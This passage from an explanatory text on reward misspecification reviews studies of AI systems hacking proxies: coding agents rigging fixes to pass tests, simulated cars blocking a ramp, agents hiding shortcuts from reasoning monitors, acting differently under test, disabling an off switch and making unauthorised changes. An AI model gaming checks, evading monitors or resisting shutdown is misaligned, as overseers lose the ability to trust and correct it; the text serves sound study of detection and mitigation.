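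Claude Sonnet 4 found a loophole in 11 of 49 tasks (22%). Over three attempts, the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 found one in 58% of the tasks on average, and in 35 of the 49 at least once. One false fix turned off the repair only when it detected that a particular test was running. Loopholes like these get rewarded in practice. Rajan also checked 873 solutions that had passed their tests and entered the training data of an existing coding system, and a language model judged 60 of them (7%) to be wrong.

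The models were less reliable at distinguishing loopholes from correct fixes. When Claude Sonnet 5.5 could not see part of the correct solution, 31% of its supposed loopholes were the correct fix. Repairs were worse, since 62% of the new tests a model wrote to close loopholes also rejected the correct solution. A language model reported that seven tasks had been repaired, but only one had. Results improved greatly when Rajan kept only tests that accepted the correct solution and rejected the wrong one. In the coding system's data, this produced working tests for 290 of 324 wrong fixes.

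Designers who find many loopholes can decide which to fix first by estimating how often training would reward each one. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, studied a small language model that learned mathematics from the verdicts of another model, the judge. Some judges accept worthless answers, such as a single bracket or the words "Thought process:". Training can reinforce such an answer only if the learner produces it and the judge accepts it, so Lyu and colleagues multiplied the rates of these two events. If the learner gives 256 answers per training step, and 4% are a lone bracket that the judge accepts 63% of the time, the bracket is rewarded about 6.5 times per step. An answer that the judge accepts 90% of the time but the learner gives only 0.3% of the time is rewarded about 0.7 times per step, so the bracket should spread first.

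In all 12 of the main training runs where the learner exploited a loophole, the product identified the first one it used. The judge's acceptance rate alone did so in six. Lyu and colleagues also recorded predictions before ten further runs and were right in nine. But they considered only 14 known kinds of worthless answer, and they had first taught the learner to produce them because it hardly ever did so by itself. The method also gives little information about later loopholes, which sometimes displaced the first.

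A traffic designer could rank shortcuts in the same way, by how easily a system would find them early in training and how reliably they would increase its reward. Doing nothing would rank near the top on both. The ranking would be a guess, since Lyu and colleagues tested only answers to mathematics problems.

People and language models can only check strategies they have imagined. Rajan's tests were the same for both models, but the newer one found loopholes in more than twice as many tasks, so the older model's failure to find one was weak evidence that a task was sound. Traffic is harder to check than software because there is no correct solution to compare a proposal with. In a simulator, one system had cars block a motorway on-ramp to keep the traffic ahead moving fast. A designer who rewards high average speed will probably think of speeding, but may not think of this strategy.

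## What can tests in a simulator reveal?

The blocked on-ramp example comes from *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022). Other researchers had collected examples of reward hacking, but few had systematically studied when it appears. Pan and colleagues wrote deliberately flawed reward functions, trained AI systems of different strengths on them in simulators, and scored the results on a true objective that was not used in training.

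### The cars that never merged

In the traffic simulator, cars join a motorway from a ramp. Most of them follow a standard mathematical model of human driving, so they go as fast as they can but slow down when they get too close to the car in front. A neural network drives the others. It receives the position and speed of each of its cars and of the cars directly ahead and behind, and sets how hard each of its cars accelerates or brakes.

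The true objective was short journeys without much hard acceleration. The proxy replaced journey time with the average speed of the cars, which seems almost equivalent. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the motorway traffic slightly. Larger networks kept their cars stopped on the ramp. The cars on the motorway no longer had to make room for merging cars and greatly outnumbered the stopped ones, so the average speed rose.

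Suppose 20 cars all travel at 26 metres per second, so their average speed is 26. If two of them stop on the ramp and the other 18 speed up to 30, the average rises to (18 × 30 + 2 × 0) ÷ 20 = 27. The proxy has improved even though two cars will never arrive.

Measuring journey time would expose the blockade only if the tester counts the stopped cars as still travelling when the test ends. Suppose each car has 1,560 metres to go, which takes 60 seconds at the original speed and 52 at the higher one. If the tester leaves out the stopped cars, journey time appears to fall from 60 seconds to 52.

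| Average journey time, in seconds | All cars merge | Two cars stay on the ramp |
|---|---|---|
| Finished journeys only | 60 | 52 |
| All cars, in a test lasting 100 seconds | 60 | 57 |
| All cars, in a test lasting 10 minutes | 60 | 107 |

The first two measures make the blockade look like an improvement. With these numbers, the average for all cars gets worse only if the test lasts more than 132 seconds.

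### Nine flawed objectives

Pan and colleagues built nine flawed proxies across four simulators. Besides traffic, these covered a government's response to a pandemic, insulin doses for a patient with diabetes, and the video game *Riverraid*, in which the player flies a plane along a river. The proxies contained three kinds of error:

- **Wrong weights.** The proxy includes the right things in the wrong proportions. For example, it counts both journey time and hard acceleration, which wastes fuel, but gives acceleration too little weight.
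- **Wrong concept.** The proxy uses a different quantity to represent the same idea, such as average speed in place of journey time.
- **Wrong scope.** The proxy covers too small an area or too short a time. A city that measures speed only on its motorways may push congestion onto local streets.

The next table shows whether the true objective got worse as the networks grew, and whether it did so suddenly.

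| Simulator | Flaw in the proxy | Kind of error | Harm? | Sudden? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too little weight on acceleration | Weights | No | No |
| Traffic | Too little weight on lane changes | Weights | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed in place of journey time | Concept | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Scope | Yes | Yes |
| Pandemic | Too little weight on health | Weights | No | No |
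| Pandemic | Political cost left out | Concept | Yes | Yes |
| *Riverraid* | Too little weight on smooth movement | Weights | No | No |
| *Riverraid* | Penalty for shooting | Concept | No | No |
| Insulin | Health risk in place of cost | Concept | Yes | No |

Five of the nine proxies led to harm, and in four of those five the harm appeared suddenly at a certain network size. Proxies with wrong weights led to harm in one case out of four, and those with wrong concepts in three out of four. Nine cases are too few to establish a pattern. They also can't show how often ordinary reward functions fail, since the researchers chose these proxies for their flaws.

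"Harm" here means a lower score on what the researchers defined as the true objective, and some of their definitions are open to dispute. In the pandemic simulator, which uses population data from Austin, Texas, a network sees each day's test results and can tighten, relax or keep the current restrictions. The true objective combined health, the economy and political cost, but the proxy left out political cost. Larger networks imposed strict rules earlier than smaller ones. This kept both intensive care use and the average level of restrictions low, but people faced strict rules while hospitals were still quiet, which might cause unrest. Many voters would probably accept that trade, so this failure is much less clear than the one on the ramp.

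The insulin case is similar. The proxy was the patient's health risk, and the true objective was the expected cost to a patient with little money. Larger networks reduced the risk but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues put a unit of insulin at $0.32 and an emergency visit for low blood sugar at $1,350, so extra insulin covers its cost only if it prevents at least one visit for about every 4,200 units. The larger networks' treatment did not meet that standard. A doctor might still prefer it and consider health risk the better objective.

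One of the *Riverraid* proxies turned out to be harmless although it measured the wrong thing. It rewarded the plane for surviving as long as possible while shooting as little as possible, but the true objective was the game's own score. Larger networks steered better and so survived longer. This was the easiest way to raise the proxy, and it also raised the score because the plane earned points by passing checkpoints.

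Optimizing a proxy can cause harm even when the proxy is positively correlated with the true objective. Pan and colleagues measured this correlation early in training and at the point where the proxy was highest. It fell during training but mostly stayed clearly positive, even in cases of reward hacking. Only average speed on the on-ramp had a negative correlation.

Goodhart's law applies here. Higher average speed goes with shorter journeys while every car merges, but not once a system raises the average by stopping cars. Correlation is still a useful first check, because the most closely correlated pairs showed no reward hacking and the negatively correlated pair showed the most.

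### Training at rising strength

Designers can also use the experiment as a test. They choose a measure of the outcome they care about and keep it out of the reward function. They then train several versions of the system, each stronger than the last, on the same proxy, and plot both the proxy and the outcome measure. If the proxy keeps rising after the outcome measure starts to fall, they inspect what the system does at that point.

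An agent can be made stronger in several ways, and a test that varies only one of them can miss a failure. Pan and colleagues mainly varied the size of the network, by a factor of 100 to 10,000. In *Riverraid*, a proxy that gave too little weight to smooth movement did no harm as the networks grew. But when the researchers trained a network for longer on such a proxy, the true objective improved at first and then declined.

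When the traffic network was given finer control over acceleration, the proxy stayed about the same while the true objective got worse. In the pandemic simulator, more testing gave the network better information about infections, with a similar but smaller effect. Someone watching only the proxy for a suspiciously good score would have noticed nothing in either case.

The main reason to test strong versions is that behavior can change suddenly. In the safety and mobility example, the gains shrank before they turned into losses, so measuring utility gave some warning. On the ramp, the smaller networks merged normally, and a designer extrapolating from them would have wrongly expected larger networks to do the same. It therefore makes sense to train at least one version that is stronger than the planned release, though the threshold for a sudden change may be higher still.

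Language models show a similar pattern. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) found that visible reward hacking appeared only above a certain model size, in models that also showed measurable signs of having learned how the proxy works. Models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) from three families ended up hacking in 45% to 50% of cases, so the result does not depend on one company's design. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), stronger optimisation leads models to exploit the biases of whoever judges their answers, and eventually to tamper with the tests themselves.

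A recent experiment at Meta used a hidden measure while an AI system wrote exam problems for other AI systems, the solvers. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) told the system to make the problems difficult, and kept a revision only if the solvers scored lower than before. Lower scores are a risky proxy for difficulty, because the easiest way to make every solver fail is to set impossible problems. The system could also exploit weaknesses of the particular solvers used.

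To catch the second shortcut, the researchers also tested the problems on an extra solver, whose results they hid from the system that wrote the problems. In one run where people had given detailed instructions, the main solver scored 43.5 out of 100 on the final problems and the hidden solver scored 39.1, so the problems were hard in general. But a hidden solver can't expose impossible problems, because every solver fails on them. The researchers needed separate checks on whether the problems were valid and feasible. One revision had the lowest solver score of its run so far, 47.4, but failed the feasibility check.

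The hidden measure also loses its value if designers use it to choose which version to release. If a designer trains twenty versions and releases the one with the best hidden score, that score has become a target, even though none of the versions had access to it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) makes the same point about any process in which a verdict affects which behaviour is kept, with or without formal training. Designers therefore need one measure for choosing between versions and another for the final check.

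### Comparing a new system with a trusted one

Sometimes nobody can measure the true objective often enough to follow this procedure, so Pan and colleagues tried to detect bad behaviour without relying on that objective. They took a small or medium-sized neural network whose results people had found acceptable and used its learned policy as the trusted policy. A detector then compared each new learned policy with the trusted one.

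At regular intervals during the new system's run, the detector compares how likely the new system and the trusted one would be to take each possible action in the current situation. The difference is large if the new system brakes hard where the trusted one would almost certainly accelerate. The suspicion score is either the average or the range of these differences over the whole run.

The researchers scored the detectors by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a detector gives a higher suspicion score to a randomly chosen bad system than to a randomly chosen good one. A perfect detector scores 100%, and random guessing scores 50%. For the on-ramp with speed as the proxy, there were 7 bad learned policies and 16 acceptable ones, which makes 112 pairs of one bad and one acceptable policy. The weakest detector scored 52.7%, ranking 59 pairs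 correctly, and the best scored 71.4%, ranking 80 correctly.

The three detectors in the table use two standard formulas for the distance between sets of probabilities, the Jensen–Shannon divergence and the Hellinger distance.

| Task and flaw in the proxy | Average Jensen–Shannon | Average Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-ramp, wrong weights | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| On-ramp, speed measured only near the merge | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
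| On-ramp, speed in place of journey time | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Narrowing road, wrong weights | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| Pandemic, political cost left out | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

Every detector fell below 60% on at least one task. The range detector was the best on the two tasks where the others did poorly but the worst on the other three, so a designer facing a new task would not know which detector to trust. The results may also somewhat overstate the detectors' performance, because the researchers left out every learned policy that was hard to classify as good or bad. With only 10 to 23 learned policies per task, a few different rankings would change the percentages noticeably.

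These detectors measure how much a system differs from a trusted one, so they can flag a system for being better. For example, a car that merges more smoothly than the trusted car also behaves unusually. For the speed proxy, the trusted network had a single layer of four units, so it probably drove crudely, and many networks that drove well would have looked suspicious beside it.

A designer could also use the detector's score in training to keep a system close to ordinary behaviour. Pan and colleagues warn that the system would then be optimising against the detector, so the detector would have to be robust to this optimisation.

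### Catching agents that cheat

Developers now run similar tests on *agents*, language models that carry out tasks by issuing commands on a computer. An isolated computer replaces the traffic simulator, and the proxy is usually an automated score. Agents leave a written record of their commands, and often of their reasoning, which gives a detector much more information than a car's acceleration does.

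*BAITBENCH* (2026) planted shortcuts in machine learning tasks and tested seven leading agents on them. Judges classified 57.1% of the runs as reward hacking. Prompts that stressed valid methods reduced this by only 6.2 percentage points, and agents often submitted results that they had recognised as invalid. These figures describe tasks with planted shortcuts. Ordinary tasks may offer fewer or less obvious shortcuts, so the rate in normal work could be quite different.

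Li and colleagues, by contrast, found that their agents rarely cheated when the task explicitly prohibited it, so the researchers struggled to collect enough natural examples to study. The two results may differ because of the wording, the agents or the temptation to cheat. A developer can't assume that either result applies to a new system, but can easily try the same task with and without a prohibition.

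Testers who plant the shortcuts themselves also know exactly where to look. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) builds shortcuts into text games so that a program can determine with certainty whether an agent used one. *hacktrace* (2026) separates attempts from successes. This matters because an agent that tries to alter its grader and fails gets no higher score, but it might succeed another time.

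Finding shortcuts that nobody planted requires reading the records, and other language models increasingly do this. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) combined eleven public collections of reward hacking and tested six fairly cheap language models as detectors on 5,021 examples from six of those collections. The best model had an AUROC of 96.2%, far better than most of the traffic detectors' results.

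The detectors did worse than their average on the cases closest to real use. Two of the collections contain long records of agents using tools over many steps. The four strongest detectors with complete results were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate on these records than on the rest, and the share of hacks they caught was about 25 to 28 points lower. Quan and colleagues caution that these records also differ from the others in subject, length and labelling, so the number of steps may not be the cause.

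Extra training did not reliably fix this. When the researchers trained a small model on five collections and tested it on the sixth, it usually improved, but on one collection its AUROC dropped from 87% to 73%. Training a detector on known hacks may therefore make it worse at detecting new ones.

A detector with a good AUROC can also raise many false alarms. The best detector wrongly flagged 3.5% of honest examples. Suppose a similar detector catches 90% of hacks, and 100 of 10,000 records contain one. It will raise 90 correct alarms and about 350 false ones, so people will have to check nearly five records for each hack they find. That much checking may be practical for a final safety test, but not for every run in a large training programme.

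Li and colleagues set the harder task of finding the exact commands that made up the hack. They assembled 169 records of agents doing machine learning research, each with at least one hack. A typical record had 264 commands and more than a million characters, but only one command was a hack. One agent was supposed to make a language model answer faster, but it returned dummy text during the speed test, which raised the measured speed from 844 to 1,238 tokens (short pieces of text) per second.

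The best monitor, Claude Opus 5, scored 64.9 out of 100 on *F1*, a measure that penalises both missed hacks and false alarms. A monitor that flagged the only hacking command in a record and one legitimate command would score 67. The monitors can therefore help narrow a search but can't replace it. A language model had inserted the hacks into 128 of the 169 records, and these may be easier or harder to spot than natural ones. Since every record contained a hack, the test also doesn't show how often a monitor would flag an agent that had done nothing wrong.

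### Penalising what a model writes

Many language models write out their reasoning before they act, and some say there that they plan to take a shortcut. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes two models that learned to cheat on programming tasks that contained loopholes. GPT-OSS 120b usually wrote something like "let's cheat" first, but Kimi K2.5 did not. A monitor that searched for such remarks would usually catch GPT-OSS 120b but miss Kimi K2.5.

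Developers may be tempted to penalise a model during training for announcing its shortcuts. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning as well. Open mentions of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

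The model probably took more shortcuts as well. According to a passage from Google's safety report quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), signs of hacking in the model's solutions became 26% more common during the run. If these signs track the number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number of silent hacks rose from 11 to 46. The count of open mentions was another failed proxy, because anyone who relied on it would have recorded a large improvement while the behaviour got worse.

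This was one small run, and the model was not part of any product. But the report also describes a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, so the penalty probably caused the change in the first. Google gives the result as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

An earlier experiment, by Bowen Baker and colleagues in 2025, found a similar danger but also a benefit. According to the summary in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, light pressure from a monitor at first improved both the agents' abilities and their honesty about the task. Under heavy pressure, the agents kept exploiting the tests while writing reasoning that looked innocent. Developers who put no such pressure on the reasoning therefore give up a possible improvement to keep a source of evidence. That seems sensible, since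 it is hard to tell from the reasoning itself when light pressure has become heavy.

A model's reasoning may not stay informative even if designers leave it alone. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), models trained on a faulty reward cheated at least 59% of the time on programming tasks, compared with at most 15% for the control models. The monitor's main error was missing the cheating. Some models' reasoning had shrunk to short phrases that contained nothing to check. A stronger monitor found more of the programming hacks when the reasoning included a draft of the solution, because it could check the draft for errors. The stronger monitor did not help on a task where the models exploited a biased judge, because their reasoning rarely mentioned the bias.

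Records of what an agent did are harder to disguise than its explanation of why. In one of Quan and colleagues' tests, a detector had an AUROC of 97.7% on complete records but only 64.5% on the reasoning alone. Some of that drop may come from records that contain little reasoning. Still, a developer who has to choose should keep the commands and final files, and use the reasoning to find things to investigate.

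A model that can recognise a test may behave well only during tests, as models did in IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave*. Its good results in tests are therefore weaker evidence of how it will behave outside them.

### Harms outside the simulation

A simulator can also produce failures that would never happen in reality. Some of the *Riverraid* networks found a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level while the game's clock kept running. The plane survived without firing a shot, which the proxy rewarded. The designers still learn that their reward function does not penalize a plane for staying still, and they can quickly fix both the bug and the reward function.

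Missing harms are more serious, and they come in two kinds. Some occur in the simulation but nobody measures them. For example, the simulator tracks the positions of the stopped cars on the ramp even if nobody checks them. If designers save complete records of every run, they can calculate a new measure, such as the longest time any single car waited, when someone later raises a concern.

Other harms can't occur in the simulation at all. The simulated drivers have rules for how closely to follow the car ahead, but not for whether to give up a job across town after a month of blocked ramps. A simulation of a single Waymo car at a dark traffic light would have shown it requesting help and then crossing safely. To show the jam in San Francisco, someone would have had to think of simulating a whole fleet during a citywide power cut, with a limited number of remote employees.

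Simulated people are a particular weakness of these tests because designers have to decide in advance how the people will react. If simulated pedestrians always step aside, a robot that barges through a crowd will look safe. A robot that relies on pedestrians' cooperation will look dangerous if they never do.

The same problem can make a companion measure useless. In the city whose AI system runs the traffic lights, the companion measure is the number of bicycle trips, which would fall if the system made cycling impossible. But most simple traffic simulations take the number of trips as an input. If the designers enter 4 million bicycle trips a year, the simulation will still contain 4 million when cyclists' waiting times at red lights rise, so the companion measure will not change.

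The designers can add a rule to the simulator that some cyclists give up. If they assume that each extra minute of waiting puts off 10% of cyclists, a system that adds two minutes would reduce the number of trips in the city by about 800,000 a year. That estimate depends on the assumed 10%, which running the simulation again cannot test.

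## Can a system avoid harms its designers did not list?

Designers who inspect an objective on paper or test it in a simulator find only the harms that somebody thought to model or measure. Two kinds of method try to avoid harms without a complete list of them. One lowers a system's score when it changes the world more than its task requires. The other keeps the system close to behaviour that people already know.

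### Charging for change

An *impact penalty* is a term subtracted from a system's score for changing the world in ways its task did not call for:

score = task reward − λ × impact

The number λ (lambda) sets how much reward one unit of impact cancels.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, explain the aim with a vase and an omelette. A robot crossing a room can walk around a vase, but a robot making an omelette has to break eggs. A ban on all irreversible changes would protect the vase but also prevent the robot from making the omelette. A penalty of the right size would outweigh the few seconds saved by breaking the vase, but not the value of making the omelette.

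The hard part is measuring impact. An obvious measure is whether the system could still restore the world to its earlier state. But this gives the maximum penalty for any irreversible change, so a robot that has broken one vase pays nothing extra for breaking a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues propose *relative reachability*, which covers every possible state of the world:

impact = average over all states s of max(0, R(baseline, s) − R(now, s))

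R(x, s) measures how easily the system could get from state x to state s. It is 1 if the system is already in s, falls as the number of steps rises, and is 0 if s is out of reach. The baseline is a state chosen for comparison, such as the one the world would be in if the system had done nothing. For example, three vases can be whole or broken in eight combinations. Breaking one vase puts four of these out of reach, breaking two puts out six, and breaking all three puts out seven, so the penalty grows with the damage.

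Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, use goals in place of states. In their method, *attainable utility preservation*, designers give the system a set of extra goals. The system doesn't pursue them, but it learns how well it could achieve each one:

impact of an action = Σ |Qᵢ(action) − Qᵢ(nothing)| ÷ Σ Qᵢ(nothing)

Qᵢ(action) is the best score the system could still get on extra goal i after taking the action, and Σ means the sum over all the extra goals. A factory robot that breaks a machine can no longer make any product that requires it, so the robot does worse on many goals at once, probably including the one its designers should have given it. Because of this overlap, the extra goals can be random. In one test, five random goals were enough to prevent the side effect.

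### Choosing λ in the invented town

Suppose the invented town's council scores each proposal by the number of deaths it avoids, minus λ for every million trips it affects. The closures avoid 10 deaths and affect 50 million trips. The walking ban avoids 10 deaths and affects 10 million trips. The redesign avoids 6 deaths, and its roadworks affect 1 million trips.

| λ | Closures | Walking ban | Redesign | Do nothing | Best choice |
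|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 6 | 0 | Closures or ban |
| 0.2 | 0 | 8 | 5.8 | 0 | Ban |
| 1 | −40 | 0 | 5 | 0 | Redesign |
| 5 | −240 | −40 | 1 | 0 | Redesign |
| 10 | −490 | −90 | −4 | 0 | Do nothing |

Redesign ranks above the ban once λ exceeds 4/9, or about 0.44, and below doing nothing once λ exceeds 6. The upper limit is more than thirteen times the lower one, so a rough estimate of λ is enough here. The town's prices, $12 a trip and $10 million a death, imply a λ of 1.2.

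A designer who has no such prices can start with a high λ and lower it until the system does something useful, as Turner and colleagues suggest. In the town, the system does nothing until λ falls just below 6, when it chooses the redesign. This procedure finds the option that avoids the most deaths per million trips affected (6 for the redesign, 1 for the ban and 0.2 for the closures), but it doesn't check whether that option is worth having. If nobody had proposed a redesign, the designer would have stopped at the walking ban, which looks useful but costs the town $20 million more than it gains.

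The penalty works in this example only because the council tracks trips. If impact meant kilometres of road altered, the redesign would have the largest impact, while the ban, which needs only signs, would have almost none. The ban would then score best at practically any λ. Designers who use an impact penalty don't have to decide in advance that losing trips is bad, but they must include trips in their description of the world. The phrase "all states" in the formula for relative reachability covers only states that differ in this description.

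### What would have happened otherwise?

Krakovna and colleagues tested different baselines in *gridworlds*, tiny simulated worlds made of squares. They gave each system a hidden score, where 1 meant the behaviour they wanted and 0 meant the harmful behaviour.

In one gridworld, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry person while the system heads for a goal square. If the side-effect penalty uses the world's starting state as its baseline, the person eating the sushi counts as an irreversible change. With this baseline, the system took the sushi off the belt under both the relative reachability and attainable utility penalties, and scored 0. It scored 0.8 without a penalty, so the penalties caused the harm. A traffic system with the same baseline would have an incentive to prevent any lasting change in the town, such as families moving in or a new school opening.

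Using the world as it would be if the system had never acted as the baseline solves the sushi problem but can lead the system to undo its own good work. In a second gridworld, the system earns a reward for saving a vase that is about to fall off a conveyor belt. The vase breaks in the baseline, so the penalty counts the vase as an impact for as long as it stays whole. Under several versions of the penalty, the system lifted the vase off, collected the reward and put the vase back on the belt to break. A traffic system with such a penalty would likewise keep being penalized for a pedestrian whose life it had saved.

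Both research groups therefore prefer to compare each action with doing nothing at that moment, which penalizes each change only once. But this comparison misses delayed effects if it looks only at the next step. If the system puts a vase on the belt, the vase breaks a few steps later, when doing nothing would also let it break. The system therefore has to predict and compare what would follow from acting and from doing nothing.

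Turner and colleagues tried several versions in five gridworlds. The system had to avoid wedging a crate in a corner, bumping into a person, disabling its off switch, saving a vase and then breaking it, and blocking a pallet on its way to someone.

| Version | Tests passed, out of 5 |
|---|---|
| Attainable utility preservation, with prediction | 5 |
| Same, without a model for predicting delayed effects | 4 |
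| Same, compared with never having acted | 4 |
| Same, penalising only losses | 4 |
| Same, compared with the starting state | 3 |
| Relative reachability, early version | 3 |
| No penalty | 2 |

Turner and colleagues expect that relative reachability would also pass all five tests if it used their other design choices. The baseline therefore probably mattered more than the choice between states and goals.

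These tests show that particular mistakes are avoidable, but the tests were easy in two ways. The systems that predicted delayed effects had a perfect model of their world. Krakovna and colleagues also set the size of the penalty for each gridworld by trying eight values and keeping the one with the best hidden score, which designers can't do for a harm nobody has thought of.

Doing nothing can also be dangerous. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road, which would crash if the system did nothing. Spilling coffee in the car then carries no penalty, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. For a system that runs traffic lights, doing nothing might mean leaving every light unchanged. Drivers at a red light would then wait forever in the baseline, so the system could hold them there without penalty. Last year's signal timetable would be a much better baseline,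 but someone has to choose a suitable baseline for each new task.

### A larger test

The gridworlds had a few dozen states each. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a harder test based on Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of cells grow and die by fixed rules. It concluded that impact penalties needed more research before they could work in large, changing worlds.

*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested attainable utility preservation there the following year. The system earned points for creating or removing cells of certain colours. The reward ignored green cells, and the researchers measured how much the system disturbed them. They used only one extra goal. A neural network learned to compress each view of the game into a single number, and the goal was to make that number high.

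| Task | Side effects, as a share of those without a penalty | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Create cells, few green patterns | 28% | Higher |
| Create cells, more green patterns | 63% | Lower |
| Create cells while others appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |
| Remove cells | About 75% | About the same |

One automatically generated goal prevented an impressive amount of damage to cells that nobody had told the system to protect. But even in the best case more than a quarter of the damage remained, and the researchers tested each system on levels it had trained on. The choice of extra goal also mattered. When the researchers replaced the network's number with a random combination of what the system could see, side effects fell by 48% in the task with randomly appearing cells but only slightly in the others.

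A simpler penalty, applied for every cell that differed from its starting state, prevented more damage than attainable utility preservation in two of the tasks where little changed on its own. In the task where cells appeared at random, the system with this penalty wandered around and usually earned no reward.

The main tests used a λ of 0.1. At 0.5 the system became more cautious, and at higher values it stopped moving altogether. The same problem had occurred in the gridworlds. Reaching the goal there earned 1 point but ended the game, which made all the extra goals unattainable and so had an impact of 1. The total was therefore 1 − λ, which is negative when λ is above 1, so at those values the system never finished its task.

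### When the task is to change things

A city hires a traffic manager to change how people travel, so a penalty on change may rule out the best plans. In the invented town, the redesign makes all 100 million trips safer. If the council counted every changed trip, better or worse, the redesign would score 6 − 100λ. It would beat doing nothing only when λ was below 0.06, and would lose to the walking ban at every λ.

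Penalising only losses avoids this result, but it does not deter a system from disabling its off switch, since doing so loses no options and gains many. In the 2019 gridworlds, the version of attainable utility preservation that penalised only losses did disable the switch. Turner and colleagues therefore penalise gains too. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) also compares the action at each step with doing nothing, but it penalises only changes for the worse. Its system so needs a way to tell good changes from bad ones, and designers had hoped to avoid specifying much of that distinction.

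Another problem is that both penalties measure what the system could still achieve, not what other people can do. Turner and colleagues note that their formula "only lightly penalizes easily reversible actions". A controller that closes a road with an electronic sign can reopen it in a minute, so the closure has little impact by this measure. But residents still lose every trip they would have made while the road was closed. The example with λ penalized those lost trips directly, which neither formula does. Impact penalties are therefore better suited to preventing irreversible harms, such as a broken vase, than reversible ones, such as empty streets.

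*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) replaces the extra goals with scores from several overseers. Its method raises λ after each observed harm and lowers it after each safe action. This removes much of the guesswork in choosing λ, but only if someone notices the harms.

Side effects of this kind are common in current AI agents. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 leading language models on 201 simulated office tasks. The agents made unauthorised changes in 15.2% of all runs and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the goal. The rate was highest when instructions were ambiguous, but it was still 8.4% when they were clear. To detect these changes, the test relies on a statement of what the user has authorised in each task. Writing such a statement is practical for an office assistant but much harder for a system that manages a city's traffic.

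### Staying close to ordinary behaviour

The second family of methods lets a system improve on ordinary behaviour but penalises large departures from it. In the traffic example, last year's signal timetable can also serve as the description of how the city ordinarily runs.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines a proxy as a measure that is positively correlated with the true objective under ordinary behaviour. In ordinary traffic, for example, higher average speed goes with shorter journeys, which is why speed looks like a sensible target. Reward hacking occurs when a system optimised for such a proxy does worse on the true objective than ordinary behaviour does.

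These definitions are narrower than the usual ones. They exclude targets that never made sense, such as the exact opposite of what people want. They also set a threshold, so a system that does a mediocre job but still beats ordinary behaviour does not count as hacking. Under an earlier definition, from 2022, a proxy practically had to be a rescaled copy of the true objective to count as "unhackable".

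The correlation provides no evidence about situations that ordinary behaviour hardly ever produces, such as the blocked ramp in Pan and colleagues' traffic simulation.

### How much can the proxy be trusted?

Laidlaw and colleagues derive a limit on the damage. Let q be the share of time that ordinary behaviour spends in a given situation taking a given action, and let p be the new system's share. The distance between the two is

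D = √(Σ (p − q)² ÷ q)

where the sum covers every combination of situation and action. Statisticians call the sum the *chi-squared divergence*. D is zero if the new system behaves exactly as before. Dividing by q makes D large when the system often does something that used to be rare. If the system does something that never happened before, q is zero and D is infinite.

For any system with a finite D,

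gain in true objective ≥ (gain in proxy − √(1 − r²) × D) ÷ r

Both gains are measured relative to ordinary behaviour, in standard deviations, the usual measure of how much a quantity varies. Here r is the correlation between the proxy and the true objective. A rise in the proxy guarantees a real improvement only if the rise is larger than a penalty for unfamiliar behaviour, and this penalty shrinks as the correlation gets stronger.

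The proof splits the proxy into a part that follows the true objective and a leftover that doesn't. Under ordinary behaviour, the leftover has a variance of 1 − r². A system can raise the proxy through the leftover only by changing how often each situation occurs, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits that increase to √(1 − r²) × D. If the proxy has risen by more than this, the rest of the increase must come from the true objective.

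The table applies the formula to two invented changes, with a correlation of 0.8.

| Change in behaviour | Proxy gain | D | Charge | Guaranteed change in true objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A common habit goes from 50% to 60% of the time | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.12 | At least +0.10 |
| A rare habit goes from 1% to 50% of the time | 2.0 | 4.9 | 2.95 | No worse than −1.19 |

Someone who looked only at the proxy would choose the second change, because it raises the proxy ten times as much as the first, even though it could make people worse off.

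Laidlaw and colleagues turn the bound into a training method by having the system maximise the proxy minus λ × D. The formula gives λ as the proxy's standard deviation times √(1 − r²). Nobody can list every situation on a motorway, so they estimate D with a second neural network, which learns to distinguish the new system's behaviour from ordinary behaviour.

### Traffic, insulin and lockdowns

They tested the method in the same on-ramp simulation, with average speed as part of the proxy, and used a standard model of human driving as the ordinary behaviour. The true objective mainly penalises travel time, so its scores are negative, and scores closer to zero are better.

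| What controlled the automated cars | True objective (thousands) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary driving | −2.28 |
| System trained on the proxy alone | −57.38 |
| System trained on the proxy with the penalty on D | −1.15 |
| System trained on the true objective | −0.93 |

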